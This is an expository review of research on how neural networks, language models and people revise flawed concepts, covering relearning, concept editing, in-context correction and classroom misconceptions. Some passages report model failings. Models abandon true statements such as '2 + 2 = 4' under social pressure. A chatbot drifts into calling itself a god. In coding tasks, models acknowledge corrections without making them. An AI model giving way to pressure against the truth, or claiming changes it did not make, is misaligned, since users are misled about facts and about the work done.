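When a network stops giving an answer, it may have lost the knowledge or only the ability to retrieve it. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed a way to tell the difference in people. They relearn the forgotten material, and if this takes less time than learning it at first did, some of it had remained. Hetherington and Seidenberg found the same effect when they retrained a network on sums it had forgotten.

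The test needs a good control. Suppose that a language model once learned that the element of an imaginary place called Myrorak is zoridium. It may relearn this quickly because it already knows the name, the answer or the type of question, even if no link between Myrorak and zoridium remains. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these possibilities by training copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on invented facts in three ways:

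| Training | What the model reads about Myrorak | What else it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Its element is zoridium | A registry code for Myrorak |
| Control | Only its registry code | Another place's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Its element is queltrium | A registry code for Myrorak |

The control model was trained on the name and the answer, but never together. Every fact took each of the three roles across the copies, so differences in difficulty between facts could not affect the comparison. All the models then trained on about 3,000 other facts, without replay, which made them forget part of what they had learned. Finally, Zhou retrained them on the correct answer.

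The learned facts came back faster than the controls. Zhou measured the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), at five points in the first 16 updates. On average, they had risen 0.177 more for the learned facts, which means about 19 percent better odds. The difference was clearly above zero in all three training runs. Entirely new facts needed almost four updates to reach a probability of 90 percent, and having learned a fact before saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18 percent. Models that had learned a wrong answer showed no advantage over the control, so practice with the question does not explain the savings.

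This is a small effect in one small model, and the facts were only partly forgotten. When retraining began, the log-odds of the learned facts were still about 0.4 higher than those of the controls. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start, but the adjustment relies partly on extrapolation. Attempts to make the model forget more thoroughly left it unable to produce sensible text.

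On average, the models that had learned a wrong answer needed slightly more updates than the control to learn the right one, but in two of three runs the difference may have been due to chance. An early mistake was therefore at most a small obstacle. Zhou did not measure how easily a wrong answer returns after it has been corrected, which would directly test whether the correction had erased the mistake.

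Other studies also suggest that a model's answers can change while much of its knowledge stays in place. In work on "spurious forgetting" that Zhou cites, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the apparent forgetting in language models to a loss of alignment with the task. The model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it as the task requires. This is similar to the erosion that Ren and colleagues described, in which a model drifts away from the required answer format.

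In 2024, Lo and colleagues found that concepts they had pruned from language models reappeared when they retrained the models. This alone doesn't show that anything survived the pruning, because the models may have relearned the concepts from scratch. The right comparison is with a model that never had the concept, and Lee and colleagues made such a comparison in 2025, in work on removing abilities from models. They took a model with a certain ability and trained it to behave like a model that had never had that ability. It still regained the ability faster than the other model learned it.

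A correction could likewise hide a flawed concept without removing it, much as naive ideas persist in trained physicists. The model would then pass every test of its answers, but a little more training could bring the mistake back.

### Concepts that people can edit by hand

All these problems are harder to solve because the concept is hidden in the weights. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a network that keeps its concepts in a list that people can read and change. The network learns from unlabeled images of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres.

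The first part of the network encodes each object as 8 or 16 blocks of numbers. Training encourages each block to specialise in one property, such as colour or shape, because the network has to reconstruct the image from the blocks. The second part groups similar encodings within each block. Each group becomes a numbered concept, and the network stores a few typical encodings for it. For a new object, the network compares each block with the stored encodings and assigns it the concept of the nearest one.

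A person can see what a concept means by looking at the images that belong to it, or by swapping one concept for another in an object's encoding and having the network draw the result. In one trained network, this revealed two separate concepts for purple and another that mixed several colours. The person can then merge, delete or add concepts.

Deleting a stored encoding affects only objects near it, but it can cause the network to misclassify some that it previously got right. Suppose, for simplicity, that each encoding is a single number. "Cube" has stored encodings at 1 and 4, and "sphere" has one at 5, but the encoding at 4 is actually a sphere that the network grouped wrongly. A new sphere at 4.2 counts as a cube because the nearest stored encoding is 4. After someone deletes the 4, the nearest is 5, so the object correctly counts as a sphere. A cube at 2 is unaffected, but a cube at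 3.2 now counts as a sphere because it is closer to 5 than to 1.

*Neural Concept Binder* tests such revisions with sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. All the pictures for a given digit share certain properties, such as being yellow spheres, and the program has to work these out from a few examples. It then has to read 51 pictures correctly, because one mistake usually makes the puzzle unsolvable. Even with 99 percent accuracy per picture, it would read all 51 correctly only about 60 percent of the time. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, with two kinds of revision:

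| Objects | Examples per digit | No revision | Revised by GPT-4 | Revised by a simulated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ in shape and colour | 1 | 6% | 35% | 54% |
| Differ in shape and colour | 10 | 63% | 62% | 70% |
| Also differ in size and material | 1 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Also differ in size and material | 10 | 38% | 28% | 49% |

GPT-4 sometimes did harm because it described the same objects inconsistently, and so removed or merged useful concepts. The "simulated person" was a program that had access to the objects' true properties and deleted the concepts that didn't help to predict them. No real people took part, so the last column shows what well-informed corrections can achieve, not how well people would make them. The results also varied widely between the three networks tested, with a standard deviation of 37 points for the 54 percent figure.

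The network also lets people remove a shortcut directly. In another experiment, all the large cubes in one category were grey during training but had other colours in the test. A classifier that used the network's concepts scored 99 percent on images with the shortcut and 79 percent on images without it. Setting the concepts for grey to zero and retraining the classifier reduced the problem more effectively than penalising the classifier for relying on grey. Like retraining the last layer, this method requires someone to know what the shortcut is.

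The concepts in these experiments are properties of plain geometric objects, which are much easier to divide into a few independent blocks than a bird is. The quality of the list also depends on the encodings beneath it. If a block mixes an animal's shape with its background, merging or deleting concepts cannot separate them, and the first part of the network has to be retrained with gradient descent.

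## Can a language model revise a concept within a conversation?

Retraining a network to correct one concept takes time and may damage other concepts. A user who types "penguins cannot fly" into a chatbot often gets a corrected answer in the next reply, without any training. In the editing experiments, models inferred the consequences of facts supplied in the context better than those of facts written into the weights with ROME, but they stopped using the supplied facts more readily than facts learned from thousands of documents.

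### How earlier text changes a later answer

In a transformer, the attention layers carry information from a correction to a later question. For each word, an attention layer scores how relevant every earlier word is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of information from those words.

Suppose a user asks whether a penguin could escape over a fence, and the weights alone produce a score of 2 for "it can fly". If an attention layer gives 0.6 of its attention to the earlier sentence "penguins cannot fly", and that sentence contributes −5, the score becomes 2 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, and the model answers no. In a new conversation, the sentence is missing and the weights are unchanged, so the score is 2 again. The correction can also fade within a conversation. If other text reduces the sentence's share of attention to 0.3, the score rises to 0.5 and the model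 wrongly answers yes.

Text in the context can give words a new meaning, but models are poor at using that meaning. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid and had four models read a long sequence of them, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The models' activations for neighbouring words moved closer together and came to reflect the grid's layout. The models then saw a few examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", and had to apply it to another word. On a four-by-four grid, they were right about 40 percent of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 percent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Leading reasoning models did somewhat better than these four but were still unreliable.

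### Evidence added to a prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models use the text in their context much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner uses evidence. On this account, a model has learned many concepts in training, and the context determines which of them it uses in its answers.

The account uses the log-odds of a concept instead of its probability. In this form, Bayes' rule is an addition: the new log-odds are the old ones plus a term for how much better the evidence fits the concept than the alternative. For a context with N examples that all fit the concept, Bigelow and colleagues write

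log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior, which comes from training, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The number α makes later examples count for less. It would be 0 for an ideal reasoner with independent examples, but earlier studies found that language models gain less and less from each additional example.

Imagine a company that labels good news "negative" and bad news "positive". A model has to pick up the reversed labels from examples, and it starts with log-odds of −4 for them. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula becomes −4 + √N:

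| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the reversed label | Probability with steering (log-odds + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 27% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 95% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 99% |

The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If every example counted as much as the first, the model would reach 50 percent after 4 examples instead of 16.

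The last column shows the effect of steering, in which a researcher adds a feature direction to the activations. Bigelow and colleagues treat this as a change to the prior, which shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the number of examples. In the example, a shift of 1 lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50 percent from 16 to 9.

They tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The context contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Training had given these personas a low prior. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples would take the model past 50 percent,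 with a correlation of 0.97. A version with 70 billion weights needed only a few examples. In a further experiment, the model needed many more examples to learn scrambled labels for financial news than it had for the personas, but the predictions still correlated at 0.96 with its behaviour.

This could explain why a correction sometimes seems to have no effect. Moving the log-odds of the corrected answer from −4 to −3 raises its probability only from 2 to 5 percent, so the model will still almost always give the old answer, even though the log-odds have moved a quarter of the way to 0, where the probability is 50 percent. If the training text strongly supports the flawed concept, the log-odds of the corrected answer would start even lower.

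The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on the same tasks they had fitted it to. The formula also covers only choices between two concepts, based on a series of examples that all support the same one. A user's correction is usually a single statement, and the formula doesn't specify how many examples that statement counts as. The account describes how a model chooses among concepts it already has, so it doesn't explain how a model forms a new one, such as the word grid.

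Models also appear to weigh some outcomes more heavily than others. In 2024, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, gave language models learning tasks from cognitive psychology. The models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse ones. The effect reversed for the outcomes of options the models had not chosen, and it disappeared when the task did not imply that they were making choices. Bigelow's formula does not include these differences.

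### A direction for "factuality" that reverses

Bigelow and colleagues measure belief by a model's answers, so their results cannot show whether the model has changed what it represents as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a change in the activations of Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights.

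They wrote yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through space, and the correct answer was "yes" for half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations while it processed that last word. A linear probe trained on 90 percent of the questions learned to separate correct from incorrect answers, which gave them a direction for "factuality".

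To track this direction through a conversation, they used a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of (reading for the correct answer − reading for the incorrect answer)

If the probe reads 3 for the correct "No" to the question about sound and −2 for the incorrect "Yes", the question adds 5 to the margin. If the readings change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means the probe now scores incorrect answers as more factual overall than correct ones.

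In a simple game, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After this exchange and two questions with reversed answers, the margin for other general facts was below zero. The first probe may have found a direction for the answer that the context calls for, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, so that it had to find a direction separating true from false in both.

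They then used the new probe on two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot comes to claim that it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other models had produced both texts, and Gemma processed them as if it had written the chatbot's part. In both conversations the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern:

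| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, so the result for chakras is clearer. The reversal also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. A version of Gemma with 12 billion weights showed similar changes, but one with 4 billion hardly changed, perhaps because it makes less use of its context.

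These changes stayed much closer to the topic than many corrections to the weights do, but the conversations replaced right answers with wrong ones. Context can also spread a change too widely. In Park and Choi's experiment, labelled multiples of 4 in the context also changed the answers for other even numbers.

The reversal is a problem for correcting a model by steering it. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing Gemma's activations in a particular direction made it more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier text. The same push made it more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation but kept its usual effect after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

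### A changed belief or a played role

Gemma may have come to treat the claims about chakras as true, or it may have kept playing a character who makes them. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because of an experiment with fiction. They gave the model a request for a science fiction story, followed by the story, and then measured the margin again. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margin very little. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations had. The margin changed more when the model was a speaker in the text than when the model was the author of obvious fiction.

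The weaker effect of fiction doesn't settle whether the model is role-playing, because a reasoner with real beliefs would also learn less about the world from a novel than from a sincere conversation. A better argument for role-play comes from a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking, and a belief that changes this way is hard to distinguish from role-play.

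Lampinen and colleagues also partly reversed the effect of the chakras conversation by adding an exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the chatbot criticises its own earlier replies. The margin for questions about chakras moved most of the way back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts fell, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly.

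*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. In its main experiments, Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, played historical figures such as Charles Darwin. The experiments applied a linear probe for truth to the model's activations on false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. When a prompt described the character, the model answered every question about its identity in character, but its representation of what is true changed little. Even after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, these false statements had moved only 5 percent of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

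The two studies used different contexts. In Lampinen's conversations, the chatbot had already made claims like the ones in the test questions, whereas a description of Darwin's life and times need not mention the aether. An instruction to play Darwin also makes the pretence explicit, as a story does. These differences could explain the results, but nobody has varied them one at a time. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a few conversations. Because they read the activations after the answer was in place, they could not check whether the "factuality" direction causes the answers.

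On either reading, if a few turns of conversation can reverse a model's answer and a few more can reverse it back, a correction made in the context may not last as the conversation continues.

### Acknowledging a correction and acting on it

A model can also change what it states without changing what it does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate the questions with another model, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases, but changed the actions it chose in related tasks in only 40.6 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9 percent of cases and its actions in 40.0 percent. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation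 grew longer. These figures measure how easily the models change, but many of the changes may not be corrections, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, used tasks in which the right change was clear. Each began with an ambiguous request, which a later message clarified. In the paper's opening example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and writes polished prose for executives. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a software release failed. The assistant adds the causes, but the text still reads like a presentation to the board. The interpretation of one request is narrower than a concept such as "bird", but correcting it poses a similar problem, because the model has to change everything that depended on the mistake.

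Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a main dataset of 290 writing, planning and coding tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the responses. It recorded separately whether a response acknowledged the clarification in words and whether the work changed to match. It also scored "contamination", meaning traces of the old interpretation in wording, content or structure.

| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work | Average contamination |
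|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0.149 |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 0.164 |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 0.213 |

In coding, the models acknowledged corrections more often than they acted on them. The percentages imply that between 7.1 and 13.6 percent of coding responses acknowledged the correction without making it. In writing, the models acted on corrections more often than they acknowledged them, and at least 10.3 percent of responses made the change without mentioning it. Acknowledgement is therefore a poor test of whether a model has made a correction.

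Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work comes to depend on an assumption. A writer can often change the tone of a memo one sentence at a time. In a program, a wrong assumption about the data may determine how the functions call one another, so correcting it means rebuilding much of the code. This explanation is plausible, but the coding tasks were also harder in general. When the ambiguous request came first, the models fully succeeded in 24.4 percent of coding tasks and 69.3 percent of writing tasks.

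The order of the information also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0 percent of tasks when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and in 42.8 percent when it came after. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4 and 45.7 percent. The models may have done worse in the second order because they kept to their first interpretation of the request, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the position of information in a prompt can affect a model for other reasons. Keeping to a first interpretation cannot explain most of the failures, because the two models succeeded in only 54.2 and 62.3 percent of tasks even when they had all the information at once.

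In a small additional test, Lin and colleagues told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent, and the judge found no more traces of the old interpretation. This suggests that models sometimes patch an answer when they should start again. Saving a summary of the conversation raised the success rate by about 5 points but also increased contamination, and 62.5 percent of the summaries presented an open question as settled. A chatbot that stores such a summary could carry the wrong assumption into later conversations, where the user's correction is no longer in the context.

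The paper's subtitle, "LLMs Fail to Let Go", overstates these results. The models revised their work in roughly nine out of ten cases, and the average contamination was low. One model family also produced and judged the answers, and no human raters checked the scores.

### Repairing a definition against counterexamples

Correcting a concept is harder when nobody supplies the right answer. Since at least Plato, philosophers have used a method in which one person proposes a definition, another finds a case it gets wrong, and the first revises the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play both roles.

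Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, half of them nouns and half verbs. The definition of "friend", for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model had to describe a realistic case that the definition would misclassify. For "friend", this might be two colleagues who like each other but have barely spoken. Another copy then revised the definition, with instructions not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. The process then repeated with the new definition.

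Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds, six times per concept. In a second version, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The models saw all the earlier counterexamples and repairs in half of the runs, and only the current definition in the other half.

Five people with training in philosophy or linguistics, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 of the counterexamples from the runs with Claude Opus 4.5. On average they accepted 32 percent, while the same model, acting as a judge, accepted 60 percent. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the model disagreed, the person rejected a counterexample that the model accepted.

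All the judges accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun". Another definition required neighbours to live close by. The judges all rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away as a counterexample, because two miles can be close in the countryside. They disagreed about children's make-believe without fixed rules, which the model considered a game but four of the five people did not.

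The human raters also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of raters scored between 0.10 and 0.38. The model scored 0.42 against the majority of the raters. The model's judgements therefore carry some information about which counterexamples are better, but it accepts too many.

According to the same model judge, the definitions became somewhat more accurate over the first two rounds of the 50-round version and then stopped improving. Their average length kept growing, from 11 words to 95, and the share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48 to 9 percent. Access to the earlier rounds made little difference.

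Valid counterexamples may have become rarer because the definitions improved and had fewer faults. But the procedure required a repair after every counterexample, even an invalid one, so definitions that were already adequate kept changing. A person could instead reject an invalid counterexample and leave the definition alone. Some conditions came and went repeatedly, as when definitions of "expert" gained and lost the requirement to understand principles about four times in ten rounds.

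Philosophers have improved definitions over decades, but Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same short game, so it is unclear how people would compare. Some of the concepts may also have no exact definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things people call games share only overlapping similarities. If that is true of a concept, even a perfect player would keep finding exceptions to its definitions.

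### Pressure without evidence

A model should be able to revise flawed concepts without losing sound ones. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models give up sound beliefs too easily, using five statements that a model should be very reluctant to abandon: the Earth is round, the Moon landings took place, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They regard a belief as "core" to the extent that many others depend on it. Giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would disrupt all of arithmetic, a much larger change than giving up the belief that Madrid is Spain's capital.

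Each conversation began with a false claim, which the model rejected. The user then applied four kinds of pressure, none of which included evidence for the false claim:

- Appeals to friendship or trust
- Arguments that the model only repeats its training data and cannot know anything
- Use of the model's earlier concessions against it
- Criticism of the way it argues

Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one. They did not count a model that admitted some uncertainty but still affirmed the true claim.

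All eight models in the first round of tests, in October 2025, abandoned every statement, typically within three to eight turns. Eight newer models, tested in February 2026, held out for longer, and some rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked on the earlier models. But each abandoned at least one statement, usually after accepting a general point about knowledge and then applying it to that statement. This inference is bad because, although a model may be unable to check its sources independently, that is no reason to reject a statement. Most people reasonably believe that the Earth is round without having checked it themselves.

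By Bayes' rule, a model should not give way here, because a user's plea for trust is about as likely if the Earth is round as if it is flat, and so should add almost nothing to the log-odds of a flat Earth. But the plea is strong evidence about which reply the user wants. If the context mainly determines what kind of speaker the model continues as, such pressure can change its answers without providing information about the Earth. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to agree merely for the sake of argument and excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that a model could still have been playing along.

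Their criterion also makes the models look as unstable as possible, because a single failure in five runs of a conversation was enough to count. The results therefore don't distinguish a model that gave way once from one that gave way every time. They show that none of the five statements was completely safe, but not how often an ordinary user could talk a model out of one. Sokol and colleagues also didn't compare the five statements with less important ones, which would have shown whether the models abandon central beliefs less readily than peripheral ones.

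Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same conversations either. Someone who is losing an argument about scepticism can admit they have no answer and still insist that the Earth is round, and Sokol and colleagues expect people to do this more often than the models did. Experiments that give people and models the same opportunity to revise an answer can test that kind of prediction, but they also require an account of how people revise concepts.

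## How do people revise a flawed concept?

A metal spoon and a wooden spoon from the same drawer have the same temperature, but the metal one feels colder because it draws heat from the fingers faster. Many people conclude that metal is a cold material. The mistake is often part of a broader flawed concept, in which heat is a substance inside objects and a thermometer shows how much they contain. Physicists distinguish temperature from heat, which is energy passing from a warmer object to a cooler one. Students who can repeat this distinction often go back to the old idea outside the classroom. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about what has to change in these students' minds.

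### Four accounts of conceptual change

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, compared students to scientists who replace a theory. A student must first become dissatisfied with the old concept. The new one must then be intelligible and plausible, and seem likely to explain more. For example, a student who thinks heat and temperature are the same might become dissatisfied with that concept after watching ice melt in a pan. The stove keeps supplying heat, but a thermometer in the well-stirred pan stays at 0°C until the ice has gone, which the student can't easily explain. Melting a kilogram of ice takes as much heat as warming a kilogram of water by 80 degrees.

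However, people can respond to such evidence without giving up the concept. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, listed seven responses, only one of which is to adopt a new theory. A student can instead ignore the thermometer, reject the reading, decide that ice is a special case, or put the problem aside for later.

On Susan Carey's view, people revise a concept by restructuring the theory it belongs to. Wiser and Carey (1983), in *When Heat and Temperature Were One*, studied experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence who had thermometers but used a single concept for heat and temperature. On that view, a cup of tea at 90°C has more heat than a bath at 40°C because it is hotter. Once the two concepts are separated, the tea has the higher temperature, but a 150-litre bath gives off about 170 times as much heat as a quarter-litre cup when both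 cool to 20°C. A student can't get from the first view to the second by correcting single statements, because the old word "heat" sometimes means what we now call heat and sometimes means temperature.

Stella Vosniadou also thinks that children have theories, but she stresses what happens when they fit new facts into an old theory. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental Models of the Earth*, asked 60 schoolchildren about the shape of the Earth. Some had combined the round Earth of their lessons with the flat ground they could see, and described people living on a flat surface inside a hollow ball. Similarly, a student who learns that heat involves moving molecules might imagine hot molecules that carry the heat around.

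Michelene Chi argues that students misunderstand heat because they put it in the wrong category. They treat it as a substance, but it is a process that arises from countless random collisions between molecules. In Chi's view, correcting students' beliefs about heat one by one won't help until they move heat to the right category, which many of them lack. Slotta and Chi (2006) tested this with electric current, another process that students tend to treat as a substance. Students who first learned about such processes in general understood a text on electricity better than a control group. But Gupta, Hammer and Redish (2010) point out that physicists also talk about heat as a fluid that flows, and switch to another description when they need one. If so, thinking of heat as a substance is a flaw only when someone applies the idea where it fails.

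Andrea diSessa argues that students have many small ideas drawn from experience, such as that more effort brings more result, rather than a theory to replace. In this view, called "knowledge in pieces", students use only some of these ideas in any given situation. A student who calls metal cold may correctly predict a minute later that a metal spoon in hot soup will burn the fingers sooner than other spoons. *The Construction of Causal Schemes* (2014) follows school classes as they work out, mostly by themselves, how objects reach the temperature of their surroundings. One class arrived at a nearly correct explanation and another at a wrong one, though both started from similar naive ideas. Such ideas can therefore help students build a sound concept as well as hinder them.

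A student with a theory should make the same mistake across many questions, while a student with loose pieces should change answers with the situation. Researchers have compared these predictions mainly for the concept of force. Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002) found that most children answered consistently, but diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004) found much less consistency using similar questions. The result seems to depend on how researchers phrase the questions and sort the answers.

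Both views have parallels in neural networks. The Rumelhart network's regrouping of its items resembles restructuring. Retraining only the last layer of an image classifier reweights existing features, which is closer to diSessa's account.

### Evidence that the old concept survives

Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, review a growing body of evidence that people keep the old version of a flawed concept after revising it, rather than completely replacing or restructuring it. Undergraduates who have to answer quickly make some of the same mistakes as preschoolers. They classify moving things that aren't alive as living, and plants as not living. Adults in a hurry also tend to say that lightning is made of matter and that snowflakes aren't. People with Alzheimer's disease make similar mistakes about life even when they have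 plenty of time, and they define life by movement.

Young and Shtulman tested 142 children between 5 and 12 years old with statements about life and matter. Intuition gives the scientifically correct answer for some of the statements, such as "bricks take up space", and the wrong answer for others, such as the claim that heat has weight, since children often think of heat as matter. The children were 18.5 percentage points more accurate on the statements where intuition is right. A seven-minute tutorial on one of the subjects raised their accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on that subject's statements where intuition is wrong. Children who did better on brain teasers that invite a wrong first answer gained more from the tutorial. In an earlier study of adults, similar tutorials helped to close the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of statement, but the adults still took longer to answer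 when intuition was wrong.

Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, looked for the same conflict in 25 people with doctorates in physics. While in a brain scanner, each person judged 128 short statements, half about physics and half about biology. The statements came in pairs based on the same naive idea, which led to the right answer for one statement and the wrong answer for the other. For the idea that things are as cold as they feel, a pair might be "ice is colder than wood" and "in the same room, metal is colder than wood".

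| | Naive idea gives the right answer | Naive idea misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, accuracy | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| Physics, average time | 3,542 ms | 4,181 ms |
| Biology, accuracy | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Biology, average time | 3,182 ms | 3,455 ms |

Even in their own field, the physicists got about one in five of the misleading statements wrong. The scans also showed more activity in several frontal areas, including the left inferior frontal gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus on both sides, when the physicists judged these statements. Earlier research links these areas to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a ready response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues therefore suggest that the physicists still had the naive ideas and had to suppress them.

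The scans are weak evidence for this, as Allaire-Duquette and colleagues partly acknowledge. Inferring a mental process from an active brain area is risky because the same area takes part in many processes. The middle frontal gyrus also becomes active when people switch tasks or keep information in mind, so a statement that takes more thought could produce the same activity. The comparisons for physics alone used a lenient statistical threshold, with no correction for the many brain locations compared. A stricter analysis did find more frontal activity, but it pooled physics with biology. The anterior cingulate cortex, an area that helps detect conflict, was no more active for physics, although the researchers had predicted that it would be.

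A single concept with typical and untypical cases can also produce a delay. People take longer to classify a penguin as a bird than to classify a robin as one, presumably without having to suppress a belief that penguins are something else. The physicists' delay was also larger in physics (639 milliseconds) than in biology (273 milliseconds), which is surprising if expertise makes it easier to suppress naive ideas. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that the physicists reasoned more deeply about physics, and caution that the statements in the two subjects were not matched in length.

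Suppression can be tested more directly, because someone who has just suppressed an idea should be slower to use it in the next problem. Lanoë and colleagues, cited by Allaire-Duquette and colleagues, found this effect in mathematics experts who solved arithmetic word problems, though it was smaller than in other people. The difficulty of a statement doesn't explain the Alzheimer's patients' answers as easily, because they gave the childhood definition in their own words. But they could have formed that definition anew after losing the scientific one, since movement is such a conspicuous sign of life. Experiments on relearning in networks address a similar ambiguity by including a control that never learned the material. Together, the evidence makes it likely that old concepts survive in people, but the evidence that people suppress them is weaker.

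### Refutation texts and confident errors

A refutation text states the mistaken idea, rejects it and explains the correct one: "Many people think that metal is colder than wood. It isn't. In the same room they have the same temperature, but metal conducts heat away from your hand faster." A standard text gives only the explanation. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found that readers of refutation texts scored an average of 0.41 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 66 percent of that group.

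According to an influential explanation by Kendeou and O'Brien, readers notice that a new idea conflicts with an old one only if both are active in their minds at the same time. A standard text about conduction may never remind readers of their belief that metal is cold, so they can learn the new fact and keep the old belief. Kendeou and O'Brien also assume that the old idea stays in memory, so the text's explanation has to connect the new idea to enough other knowledge that it comes to mind more easily than the old one.

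When people are given the right answer, they correct confident errors more often than hesitant ones, an effect known as hypercorrection. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found this by asking people general-knowledge questions, having them rate their confidence, giving them the right answers and testing them again. The usual explanation is that the surprise makes people more attentive. Gradient descent likewise corrects confident errors most strongly.

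Most research on hypercorrection concerns single facts, but Van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues (2015) also found it with scientific misconceptions. They gave 114 eighth-grade students short texts on 16 common misconceptions. Refutation texts corrected more of the misconceptions that students held confidently than standard texts did, but no more of those they held with little confidence.

The correction may not last, however. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) retested people after a week. People still corrected confident errors more often than other errors, but when they had forgotten the right answer, they were more likely to return to their old one if they had been sure of it. Metcalfe and Miele (2014) found that a test soon after the correction helped to prevent this. A concept that seems corrected at the end of a lesson therefore needs another test later, as well as practice in retrieving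 the right answer.

### The continued influence of retracted information

People can also remember a correction and still reason from the mistake. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. When asked why there had been so much smoke, many still mentioned the paint, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less often if the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson. Without another cause, the correction left the smoke unexplained. Likewise, a student who learns only that metal isn't colder than wood still can't explain why it feels colder.

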